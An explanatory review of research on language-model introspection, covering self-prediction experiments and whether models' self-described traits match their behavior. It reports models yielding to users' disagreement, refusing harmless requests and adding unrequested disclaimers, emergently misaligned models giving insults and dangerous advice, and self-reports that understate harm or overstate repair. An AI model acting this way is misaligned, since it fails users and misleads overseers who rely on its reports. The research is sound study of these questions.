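A language model learns from a huge amount of text to estimate which word is likely to come next, and it writes by choosing one word (or part of a word) after another. Developers can then train it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called *fine-tuning*. The test has four steps:

1. Researchers give model A many prompts and record its responses.
2. They fine-tune A to answer questions about those responses, such as what the second letter would be. This is training in *self-prediction*.
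3. They fine-tune model B on the same questions and answers about A. This is training in *cross-prediction*.
4. They ask both models about A's responses to new prompts.

If model A predicts its own responses better than model B predicts them, the records can't fully explain the difference, because both models had them. A may have privileged access to information about itself, or it may just be the more capable model, so researchers repeat the test with the roles reversed.

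A and B have the same records, but they first learned from different text. Whatever shaped A's responses may also help A predict them.

### The original experiments

This form of the test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts asked for responses such as the next animal in a list, the next number in a sequence or a choice between two business decisions. The models had to predict a property of their response, such as its second letter, whether it was even or whether it was the more wealth-seeking option. Predicting the response itself would have been too easy, because a model could ignore the rest of the question and simply respond to the prompt. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

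Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 percent on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen in training. The table compares self-prediction with cross-prediction for two of the models.

| Target | Accuracy of self-prediction | Accuracy of cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|
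| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 percentage points.

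Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict how often they would give each response. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, a perfect forecaster of the second letter would answer "a" 70 percent of the time. For Llama, self-prediction training reduced the average error in these percentages from 23.0 points to 8.7 on one set of prompts, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely response to each prompt, so the model couldn't have learned these percentages directly from them.

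In another experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that they had already trained to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how it responded to other prompts. The new examples included no questions about its own behavior. On prompts where its responses had changed, its self-predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about its old responses.

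The models did much worse when the response was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the tone of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent. Training models to predict themselves also didn't consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

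Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may succeed by *self-simulation*. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This could work for a single word, but a model can't produce a whole movie review internally before it writes the first word of its answer. The explanation fits the models' successes and failures, but the experiments didn't examine what happened inside the models.

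### The similarity objection

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict itself well only because no other model resembles it as closely. If model B predicts model A's response by working out what B would say, it will be right whenever the two respond alike. People do this too. In Körner and Schütz's study, people assumed that their friends were as conscientious as they were. When A uses this method to predict itself, it has the advantage of being exactly like the target.

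The next table uses invented numbers. Similarity is how often each model gives the same response as the target.

| Predictor | Similarity to the target | Accuracy in predicting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 40% | 30% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 60% | 36% |
| Near-twin | 90% | 45% |
| The target itself | 100% | 48% |

All four rows fit the same line:

accuracy = 18 + 0.3 × similarity

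The target predicts itself 18 points more accurately than the unrelated model does, but only three points more accurately than the near-twin does, and the line accounts for even those three points. A researcher who compared the target only with the unrelated model might mistake the 18-point advantage for privileged access. If the target predicted itself with 60 percent accuracy, it would be 12 points above the line, and similarity couldn't explain the difference.

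Binder and colleagues' results for Llama and GPT-4o would look the same with or without privileged access, because the two models aren't very similar. Their experiment on changed behavior doesn't answer the objection either. After the change, GPT-4o was more like its new version than its old one, so its predictions should have moved toward the new behavior even without privileged access.

### Judgments about grammar

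Song and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than similar models do, using 21 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. Some were very similar to each other, such as versions of the same OLMo model that started training from different random settings.

The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other wasn't. They measured the model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

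direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model.

The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded .25, and it was about as high with a nearly identical model's probabilities. It was significantly lower only with the probabilities of unrelated models, by .03. When the researchers controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, models matched themselves slightly less well than similarity alone would predict. In a second experiment, models chose between two possible next words in Wikipedia articles, news, nonsense sentences and strings of random words. Again, their answers didn't match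 their own probabilities better than those of similar models.

The models usually identified the grammatical sentence correctly, so they hadn't just misunderstood the questions. But the researchers didn't fine-tune them to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before fine-tuning, so the two studies are compatible. Similarity may account for the whole advantage in fine-tuned models too, but the grammar experiments can't show whether it does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as tests of larger commercial models, might produce a positive result.

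### Reports of temperature

Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed that a model introspects when it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence and then correctly infers its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

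Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. A patient who reads a thermometer and says she has a fever gives an accurate report caused by her temperature, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is close to the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for people's explanations of their own judgments.

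In one study, researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model then said whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They seem to have based their answers on the style of the sentence, which an outsider can also see.

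The researchers then compared these self-reports with judgments by outside models that saw only the prompt and the finished sentence. The self-reports were no more accurate than those judgments, and neither did better than chance.

This is good evidence against Comşa and Shanahan's example, but temperature is hard for a model to report. It changes how the program picks a word after the model has calculated the probabilities, so the model may contain little trace of it. A model could lack access to its temperature and still have privileged access to what it is about to say.

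### Evidence from 2026

Studies from 2026 have used a wider range of tasks, and their results conflict.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its next one. Suppose a model says that a 45-year-old patient has heart disease, and a second model has to predict what it will say about a patient who differs only in age. An explanation that mentions age should help. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each explanation achieved:

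normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 percent. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the target model | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
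|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

The models' own explanations were more useful in every family, but other models' explanations provided about 88 to 95 percent of the same benefit, so most of what the explanations conveyed was not specific to the model being explained. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from models reading the reasoning they had already written out. That can't explain the advantage for Gemma 3, which was the smallest, because Gemma 3 doesn't reason in this way.

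The other models also had little evidence about the target. They only happened to give the same answer and were explaining their own choice rather than the target's. A colleague who voted for the same candidate as Laura can explain his vote, but his reasons may not be hers. The other models had to come from different families than the target, so differences between the families could also explain the target's advantage.

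*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that across its tasks, models did better on their own behavior than other models did on average (p = .021), without being fine-tuned to predict themselves. The models included GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In one task, a model predicted a particular word of its own response, and in another it worked out which version of a question had produced a response. But an average over other models doesn't show how well a very similar model would have done, and the other models had no records of the target model's behavior to learn from.

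In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did give both models the same records. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a specific change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. For example, a model had wrongly described the range of a programming function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", and the task was to predict whether it would make the same mistake if the inputs had neutral names. The researchers found the right answers by making each change and collecting new responses.

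Each model trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. On new examples, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as the trained models after reading only the original conversation and the proposed change. So most of what anyone could predict in this task was probably visible in the text.

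Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied how often models behave in certain ways rather than what they say on one occasion. In one of nine evaluations, a model had to predict in which academic subjects it would most often abandon a correct answer when someone disagreed. They tested six small and medium-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

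Using records of their own behavior in other conditions, models made predictions that correlated .19 on average with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, made predictions that correlated .28. It may have been better at interpreting records than the smaller models were, but those models also predicted no better from their own records than from another model's.

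The researchers also showed models the exact questions used in the evaluations. A model's predictions about itself then correlated .24 with its behavior, while the average of what the other models predicted about *themselves* correlated .35 with it. Averaging favors the observers, as it does with friends' ratings. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers correlated .27 with its own behavior and .25 with another model's, so self-prediction had almost no advantage.

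Models can have an advantage in predicting themselves only where they behave differently from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4 percent of the predictable variation in which academic subjects models find hard was specific to the individual model. In some evaluations of models acting as customer-service agents, most of the predictable variation was model-specific, but self-prediction was still weak. The newer models' descriptions of themselves weren't significantly more accurate than those of the smaller models, although the study couldn't rule out a small improvement.

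Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for privileged information without asking models to report it. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read a model's internal activity while it processed a question and predict whether its answer would be right. They then tested whether a probe reading another model's activity could predict the first model's correctness equally well. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B.

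Across all the questions, reading the target's own activity gave no consistent advantage. However, the models got the same questions right or wrong about 80 percent of the time on factual questions and 75 percent on math, so signs that one model will succeed are good evidence that another will. On questions that only one model got right, reading the target's own activity gave an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions and none for math.

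Choosing these questions puts the observer at a disadvantage, because signs that it will answer correctly now suggest that the target will fail. That could produce a self-advantage even without privileged information. But the observer had the same disadvantage in math, where no self-advantage appeared, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Models may differ more in which facts they remember than in which equations they can solve.

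The table sets the five studies side by side.

| Study | What the observer had | Result for the self |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | The same question and the same answer | Slightly more useful explanations |
| Naphade and colleagues | The task, but no records of the target | Better predictions on average |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Identical training records | No advantage |
| Blandfort and Pawar | The same records or the same questions | Almost no advantage |
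| Ashuach and colleagues | Its own internal activity on the same question | Advantage only on factual questions where the models' results differed |

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their observers had different evidence. In the two 2026 studies that found a general self-advantage, the other models had no records of the target's behavior. When Karvonen and colleagues and Blandfort and Pawar gave observers such records, the advantage disappeared or nearly disappeared. But a lack of records can't explain Binder and colleagues' result, because their cross-trained models had thousands of records and still predicted the target's behavior much less accurately than the target did.

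The tasks probably matter more there. A model can begin to produce a one-word response internally and use it to answer a question about that response. Predicting the effect of changing a prompt is harder because it involves comparing many full-length responses to two prompts. Blandfort and Pawar similarly argue that the calculation producing a model's next response represents what the model will say, but no single calculation represents how often it gives in to disagreement across hundreds of conversations.

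Differences in training may also matter. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to explain their own internal computations explained them better than other models did, even more capable ones. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one of the paper's tasks was to predict whether removing a hint from a question would change a model's answer, and the paper reported a self-advantage with the same two models that Karvonen's team used. Binder and colleagues had found no self-advantage on a task of this kind with GPT-4o and Llama.

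Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs, but they suggest that the advantage may be fragile or that their more varied task requires more training. Both models may have to learn how the target generally behaves before the target can benefit from any information that only it has. This takes little training with hints, but 24,000 examples may not be enough for thousands of different behaviors. Training on more data could test this explanation.

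Similarity between the predicting model and the target could still explain the positive results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also found that models explained a target better the more they resembled it, as would be expected if similarity were the cause. A more direct test would be to repeat Binder and colleagues' experiment with an observer nearly identical to the target. If this observer did almost as well as the target, similarity would be enough to explain the target's advantage. The advantage would be harder to attribute to similarity if the observer did no better than GPT-4o did at predicting Llama.

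### Predicting oneself without observing oneself

Even a clear advantage in self-prediction wouldn't show that a model is aware of its own processing. Suppose someone asks Laura what she would order at a restaurant. She can imagine reading the menu and see what appeals to her, without learning anything about how she chooses. A twin with the same tastes could predict her order almost as well by imagining the menu himself.

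Self-simulation in a language model would work in much the same way, and it would make accuracy rise with similarity. The line in the invented example is therefore compatible with a model using its own dispositions to predict itself, but it counts against the model having some further source of information that a nearly identical model couldn't match.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction in interpreting the results of Binder and colleagues and of Song and colleagues' grammar study. It accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than others, and attributes this to their privileged access to the abstractions they have learned. But it concludes that the results don't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. On this view, the two studies disagree more about whether to call the models' ability introspection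 than about what the models can do.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats introspection as requiring both privileged access and second-order computation, which means roughly that the model has to process information about its own processing. Self-simulation meets the first condition, because an outsider can't recover the simulated response from the prompt. The paper also reports that a simple classifier matched the models' performance on the tasks it studied, using only the numerical codes for the words in the prompt. Success on those tasks therefore required no information about the model's later processing.

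A model can also learn to describe its behavior correctly as a side effect of learning the behavior. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to start its responses to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model then got better at predicting its first or second word, although the training included no prediction questions. It may have learned to associate each prompt with a word and produced that word whether asked to respond or to predict its response.

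Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tried to rule out such shortcuts by keeping the visible behavior fixed. They had two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models repeat the same sentence, and after each repetition gave them a score based on their internal activity. The models had to raise the score without being told what it measured. Any effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets. However, controlling internal activity is more demanding than having access to it, so a model might detect its internal activity and still be unable to change it.

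## Whether language models' descriptions of their own traits match their behavior

The easiest way to find out whether a chatbot is cautious, honest or easily swayed is to ask it. Researchers test the answers much as psychologists test people's self-ratings. They give a model a trait questionnaire, observe it on tasks meant to bring out the same traits, and correlate its answers with its behavior. Most of these studies have found that models' self-descriptions predict their behavior poorly. The exceptions mostly involve questions about one specific behavior, or about a habit that researchers deliberately trained into the model.

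### Comparing models and comparing settings

Researchers who study people usually calculate the correlation across people. They can do the same across models, testing whether those that describe themselves as more cautious act more cautiously. Or they can run one model many times under different settings, such as temperature or the *system prompt* (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), and test whether its behavior changes along with its self-description.

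Comparing different models can give a different answer from comparing one model at different settings. Suppose model A rates its caution at 6 out of 7 and takes 20 percent of the risky options it is offered, while model B rates its caution at 3 and takes 60 percent. The self-ratings correctly show which model is more cautious. At another temperature, A rates its caution at 6.1 and takes 21 percent of the risky options. Across A's settings, higher self-rated caution goes with slightly more risk-taking, but A's description of itself is no less accurate.

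In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire, running each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures three times. Models trained to follow instructions answered more consistently than the same models before that training. Their scores also resembled those of humans in that higher conscientiousness went with higher self-regulation.

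The researchers then gave 12 instruction-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped word associations, how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy, how consistent that confidence was, and whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that human research predicts, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82 percent of all its associations in the predicted direction.

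This is good evidence that a model's Big Five scores can't be interpreted the way a person's can, but weaker evidence that models are wrong about themselves. If a model's answers barely change between settings, as with model A, there is little variation to correlate with anything. The test also assumes that traits lead to the same behavior in models as in people. A model could correctly describe itself as agreeable and still fail the test if agreeableness doesn't make models give in to users.

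Deliberately changing a model's personality creates more variation. When Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but gave in to users only slightly more often, if at all. Instructions to show self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not risk-taking in the card game. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) found something similar when several models rated the personality of another model. Their ratings matched human ratings better than that model's self-ratings did. The self-ratings mostly reflected the personality that researchers had written into the prompt.

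### Turning questionnaire statements into situations

One reason for a mismatch may be that the questionnaire and the task are about different things. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deriving the tasks from the questionnaire. It starts with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, discards those that make no sense for a chatbot, such as "I sweat when anxious", and rewords the other 155 as statements about advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" becomes a recommendation that people do so when they are upset with someone.

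Each statement was then used to create 16 situations in which a user asks for advice about two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that opposes it. In one situation, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked her savings or her work schedule. After people checked the situations, 2,262 remained. Each of 25 models responded to every situation 20 times in its own words, and another model identified which action was recommended in each response.

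The researchers compared this advice with the models' self-ratings only in situations where fewer than 70 percent of human raters preferred the same action. This restriction makes sense because even a generally cautious model can recommend acting at once when nearly everybody would. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-ratings also often failed to predict how the models ranked against one another.

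The finding about ranks is stronger evidence than the contrast between the low scores and the high rates. Those are in different units, so they don't strictly conflict, and the "impulsive" option may have been fairly mild in many of the situations. But ranking the models was also a hard test, because they tended to give the same advice. Even where people were evenly divided, single answers from ten models of different families agreed more than 80 percent of the time.

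### A questionnaire written for models

These results leave open whether words such as "impulsive" or "agreeable" describe how models differ at all. If they don't, a model's answers could fail to predict its behavior even if it knew itself well. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 new items about things chatbots are known to do to different degrees, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Their answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named:

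- responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages)
- deference (stays within the request and withholds judgment)
- guardedness (is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests)
- boldness (is original, confident and opinionated)
- verbosity (adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help)

To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the five traits. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all the responses except those from their own company's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

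| Trait | Self-ratings and human ratings | Self-ratings and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| **Average** | **.09** | **.13** | **.51** |

The models' self-ratings barely predicted how people rated them. Guardedness is the most informative trait, because human raters and model judges agreed well about which models were guarded. The human ratings had a reliability of .62, so a perfect self-rating could have correlated about .79 with them. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it among the most guarded models. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

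Verbosity was a partial exception, but with only 25 models its correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.18 to .70. The estimates for individual traits are all imprecise, but the average across traits is more precise. The upper limit of its interval is .18, so even a moderate overall relationship is unlikely.

So borrowed human vocabulary can't fully explain the earlier failures. The new traits may still not be the right ones, because Contreras took the topics from research on how models behave but grouped the items by how models answered them. Answers can correlate because the items all sound like a good assistant, even if the behaviors themselves are unrelated.

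Models also described themselves differently depending on the format of the question. Contreras wrote some items as statements to agree with and others as short scenarios with four options. Both formats covered the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other (average r = −.07). When a model's two descriptions of itself conflict, they can't both be right, though one format might still predict behavior better than the other.

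### Human and model judges as the criterion

The choice of observer matters most for responsiveness. The models' self-ratings correlated .53 with model judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings of the same models, or .26 after Contreras corrected for measurement error.

One possible reason is that the judges and the models they judged had learned a similar idea of a helpful assistant. A model's self-description and a judge's ratings might both reflect that idea and miss what bothers human readers. That would be shared method variance, which agreement among the three judges can't rule out. The evidence for a shared error is suggestive at best, because the difference between .53 and .18 was only just significant (p = .04) and Contreras didn't correct for other comparisons.

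The judges' ratings of verbosity were more obviously flawed. The trait was meant to capture unrequested additions rather than length, but the judges' ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for human ratings.

Human ratings are the better criterion for how a model comes across to people, but they aren't necessarily accurate about everything it does. Contreras also counted phrases that signal a refusal. Models that used more of them got *lower* human ratings for guardedness (r = −.42), so he treated the count as invalid and didn't interpret it. He may be right, since a list of phrases can easily pick up politeness. But the models' self-rated guardedness correlated positively with the count (r = .39), although the interval just included zero. If the count did measure caution, the models described their own caution more accurately than the human ratings suggest. Counting how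 often models actually refuse harmless requests would be a good way to test this.

### Asking about one behavior at a time

Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models about the exact behavior the study measured. An item might read "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully" instead of "I see myself as someone who is cautious". For each of 11 models, they correlated the answers with behavior across 54 combinations of settings and question wording. The models answered the questionnaire either earlier in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

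| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one condition and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting confidence honestly | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Resisting or yielding to a user's opinion | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Taking risks in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Sorting words without stereotypes | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within one conversation, models' answers to the specific questions predicted their behavior on the first three tasks about as well as people's intentions predict theirs (an average correlation of .40). Big Five scores correlated at most .07 with behavior on those tasks, even when the models had just rated themselves. Some of the failure in earlier studies therefore came from asking overly general questions.

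But the questionnaires may also have influenced the models' behavior. Each one described one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to follow whichever policy they had just read about. Schwitzgebel raised the same possibility about Vazire's volunteers. This effect is easier to test for in models, because a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers.

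For yielding to a user's opinion, the correlation between self-description and behavior disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. The models described themselves fairly consistently across the two conditions (.59), but their behavior in one was unrelated to their behavior in the other. They seem to have been following the questionnaire rather than reporting a stable tendency. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more stable but didn't restore the link with behavior in any of the other nine.

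The link between self-reports and behavior held up best for confidence, which is the strongest evidence here that self-reports can reflect a lasting tendency. The link was just as stable for stereotyping, but it was reversed, so the more strongly a model said it intended to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Kocielnik and colleagues say this fits their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That may well be true, but the models' self-descriptions were still misleading.

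### Models that name a trained habit

Researchers can also create a trait in a model, so that they know which self-description is correct. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on examples of a habit without describing the habit. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three sets of these examples. One showed risky economic choices, such as preferring a 50 percent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. Another contained computer code with security flaws. In the third, the model played a game in which it had to get someone to say a particular word without using that word itself.

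Betley's team then asked the models about themselves, with no examples in the conversation. A model trained on risky choices could describe itself as risk-seeking. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the three experiments with Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, asking questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" After a very small amount of retraining in one layer, the models showed awareness of the habit in 100 percent of answers about risk, 85 percent about code, and 56 to 66 percent about the word game. The questions asked directly about the topic of the habit, and the answers were often one word. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls such self-reports unreliable in models that haven't been specially trained to report their habits.

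In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. This can make a model produce insults and dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code to test whether the models' self-descriptions would change when their behavior changed back. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated harmfulness correlated .79 with how harmful the models' responses were.

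That is far higher than anything in Contreras's study, but the comparison is much easier because it includes versions that the researchers deliberately made very different. Retraining also improved the self-ratings more than the behavior. Among the models trained on trivia, measured harmfulness went less than half of the way back to its original level, while self-rated harmfulness went roughly 80 percent of the way, so anyone relying on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked. The harmful models' answers also may not be true reports, since a model that has learned to say alarming things may call itself evil for the same reason that it insults people.

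### Where an accurate description can come from

If a model's description of itself doesn't match its behavior, and the measure of behavior is sound, the description is inaccurate whatever access the model has to its own traits. A match is harder to interpret because the description may be based on, for example, text about how AI assistants behave or the model's earlier answers in the conversation.

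Blandfort and Pawar tested the first possibility by asking models about either themselves or "capable AI agents in general". When models were given only a description of a type of situation, their answers about themselves correlated .04 with how their behavior varied between situations, while their answers about AI agents in general correlated .16 with their own behavior. The models' slight accuracy therefore came mostly from general knowledge. Their estimates of harmful behavior were also about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, much as Epley and Dunning's students expected to be more generous than their peers.

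General knowledge about assistants can't explain Betley's results, because most assistants don't prefer risky gambles. Nor could the models have relied on their earlier choices, because the conversation contained none. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that the models must have used privileged access to their own internals. It cites research in which adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, with no other retraining, made it both choose risky options and describe itself as risk-seeking.

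That finding also supports the simpler explanation that training makes everything related to risk more likely. The model would then choose the risky gamble and also answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, without basing one answer on the other. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the patterns for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and that applying one hardly produced the self-description that went with the other. This counts against a general ability to observe one's own habits, though a model could have a separate way of detecting each. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates the ability to notice an artificial change in one's internal activity while it is happening, which is different from the ability to describe a habit.

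The answer also depends on which outside observer the model is compared with. A user who sees only the current conversation can't know that the model has learned to take risks, so the model's answer gives her information she lacks. Anyone who had read the training examples could tell her the same thing, probably more reliably. To test whether the model has privileged access to its own traits, researchers could show those examples to a copy that wasn't trained on them and ask it to describe what a model trained on them would be like. If the copy's descriptions were as accurate as the trained model's, the experiment would give no reason to think the trained model had such access.
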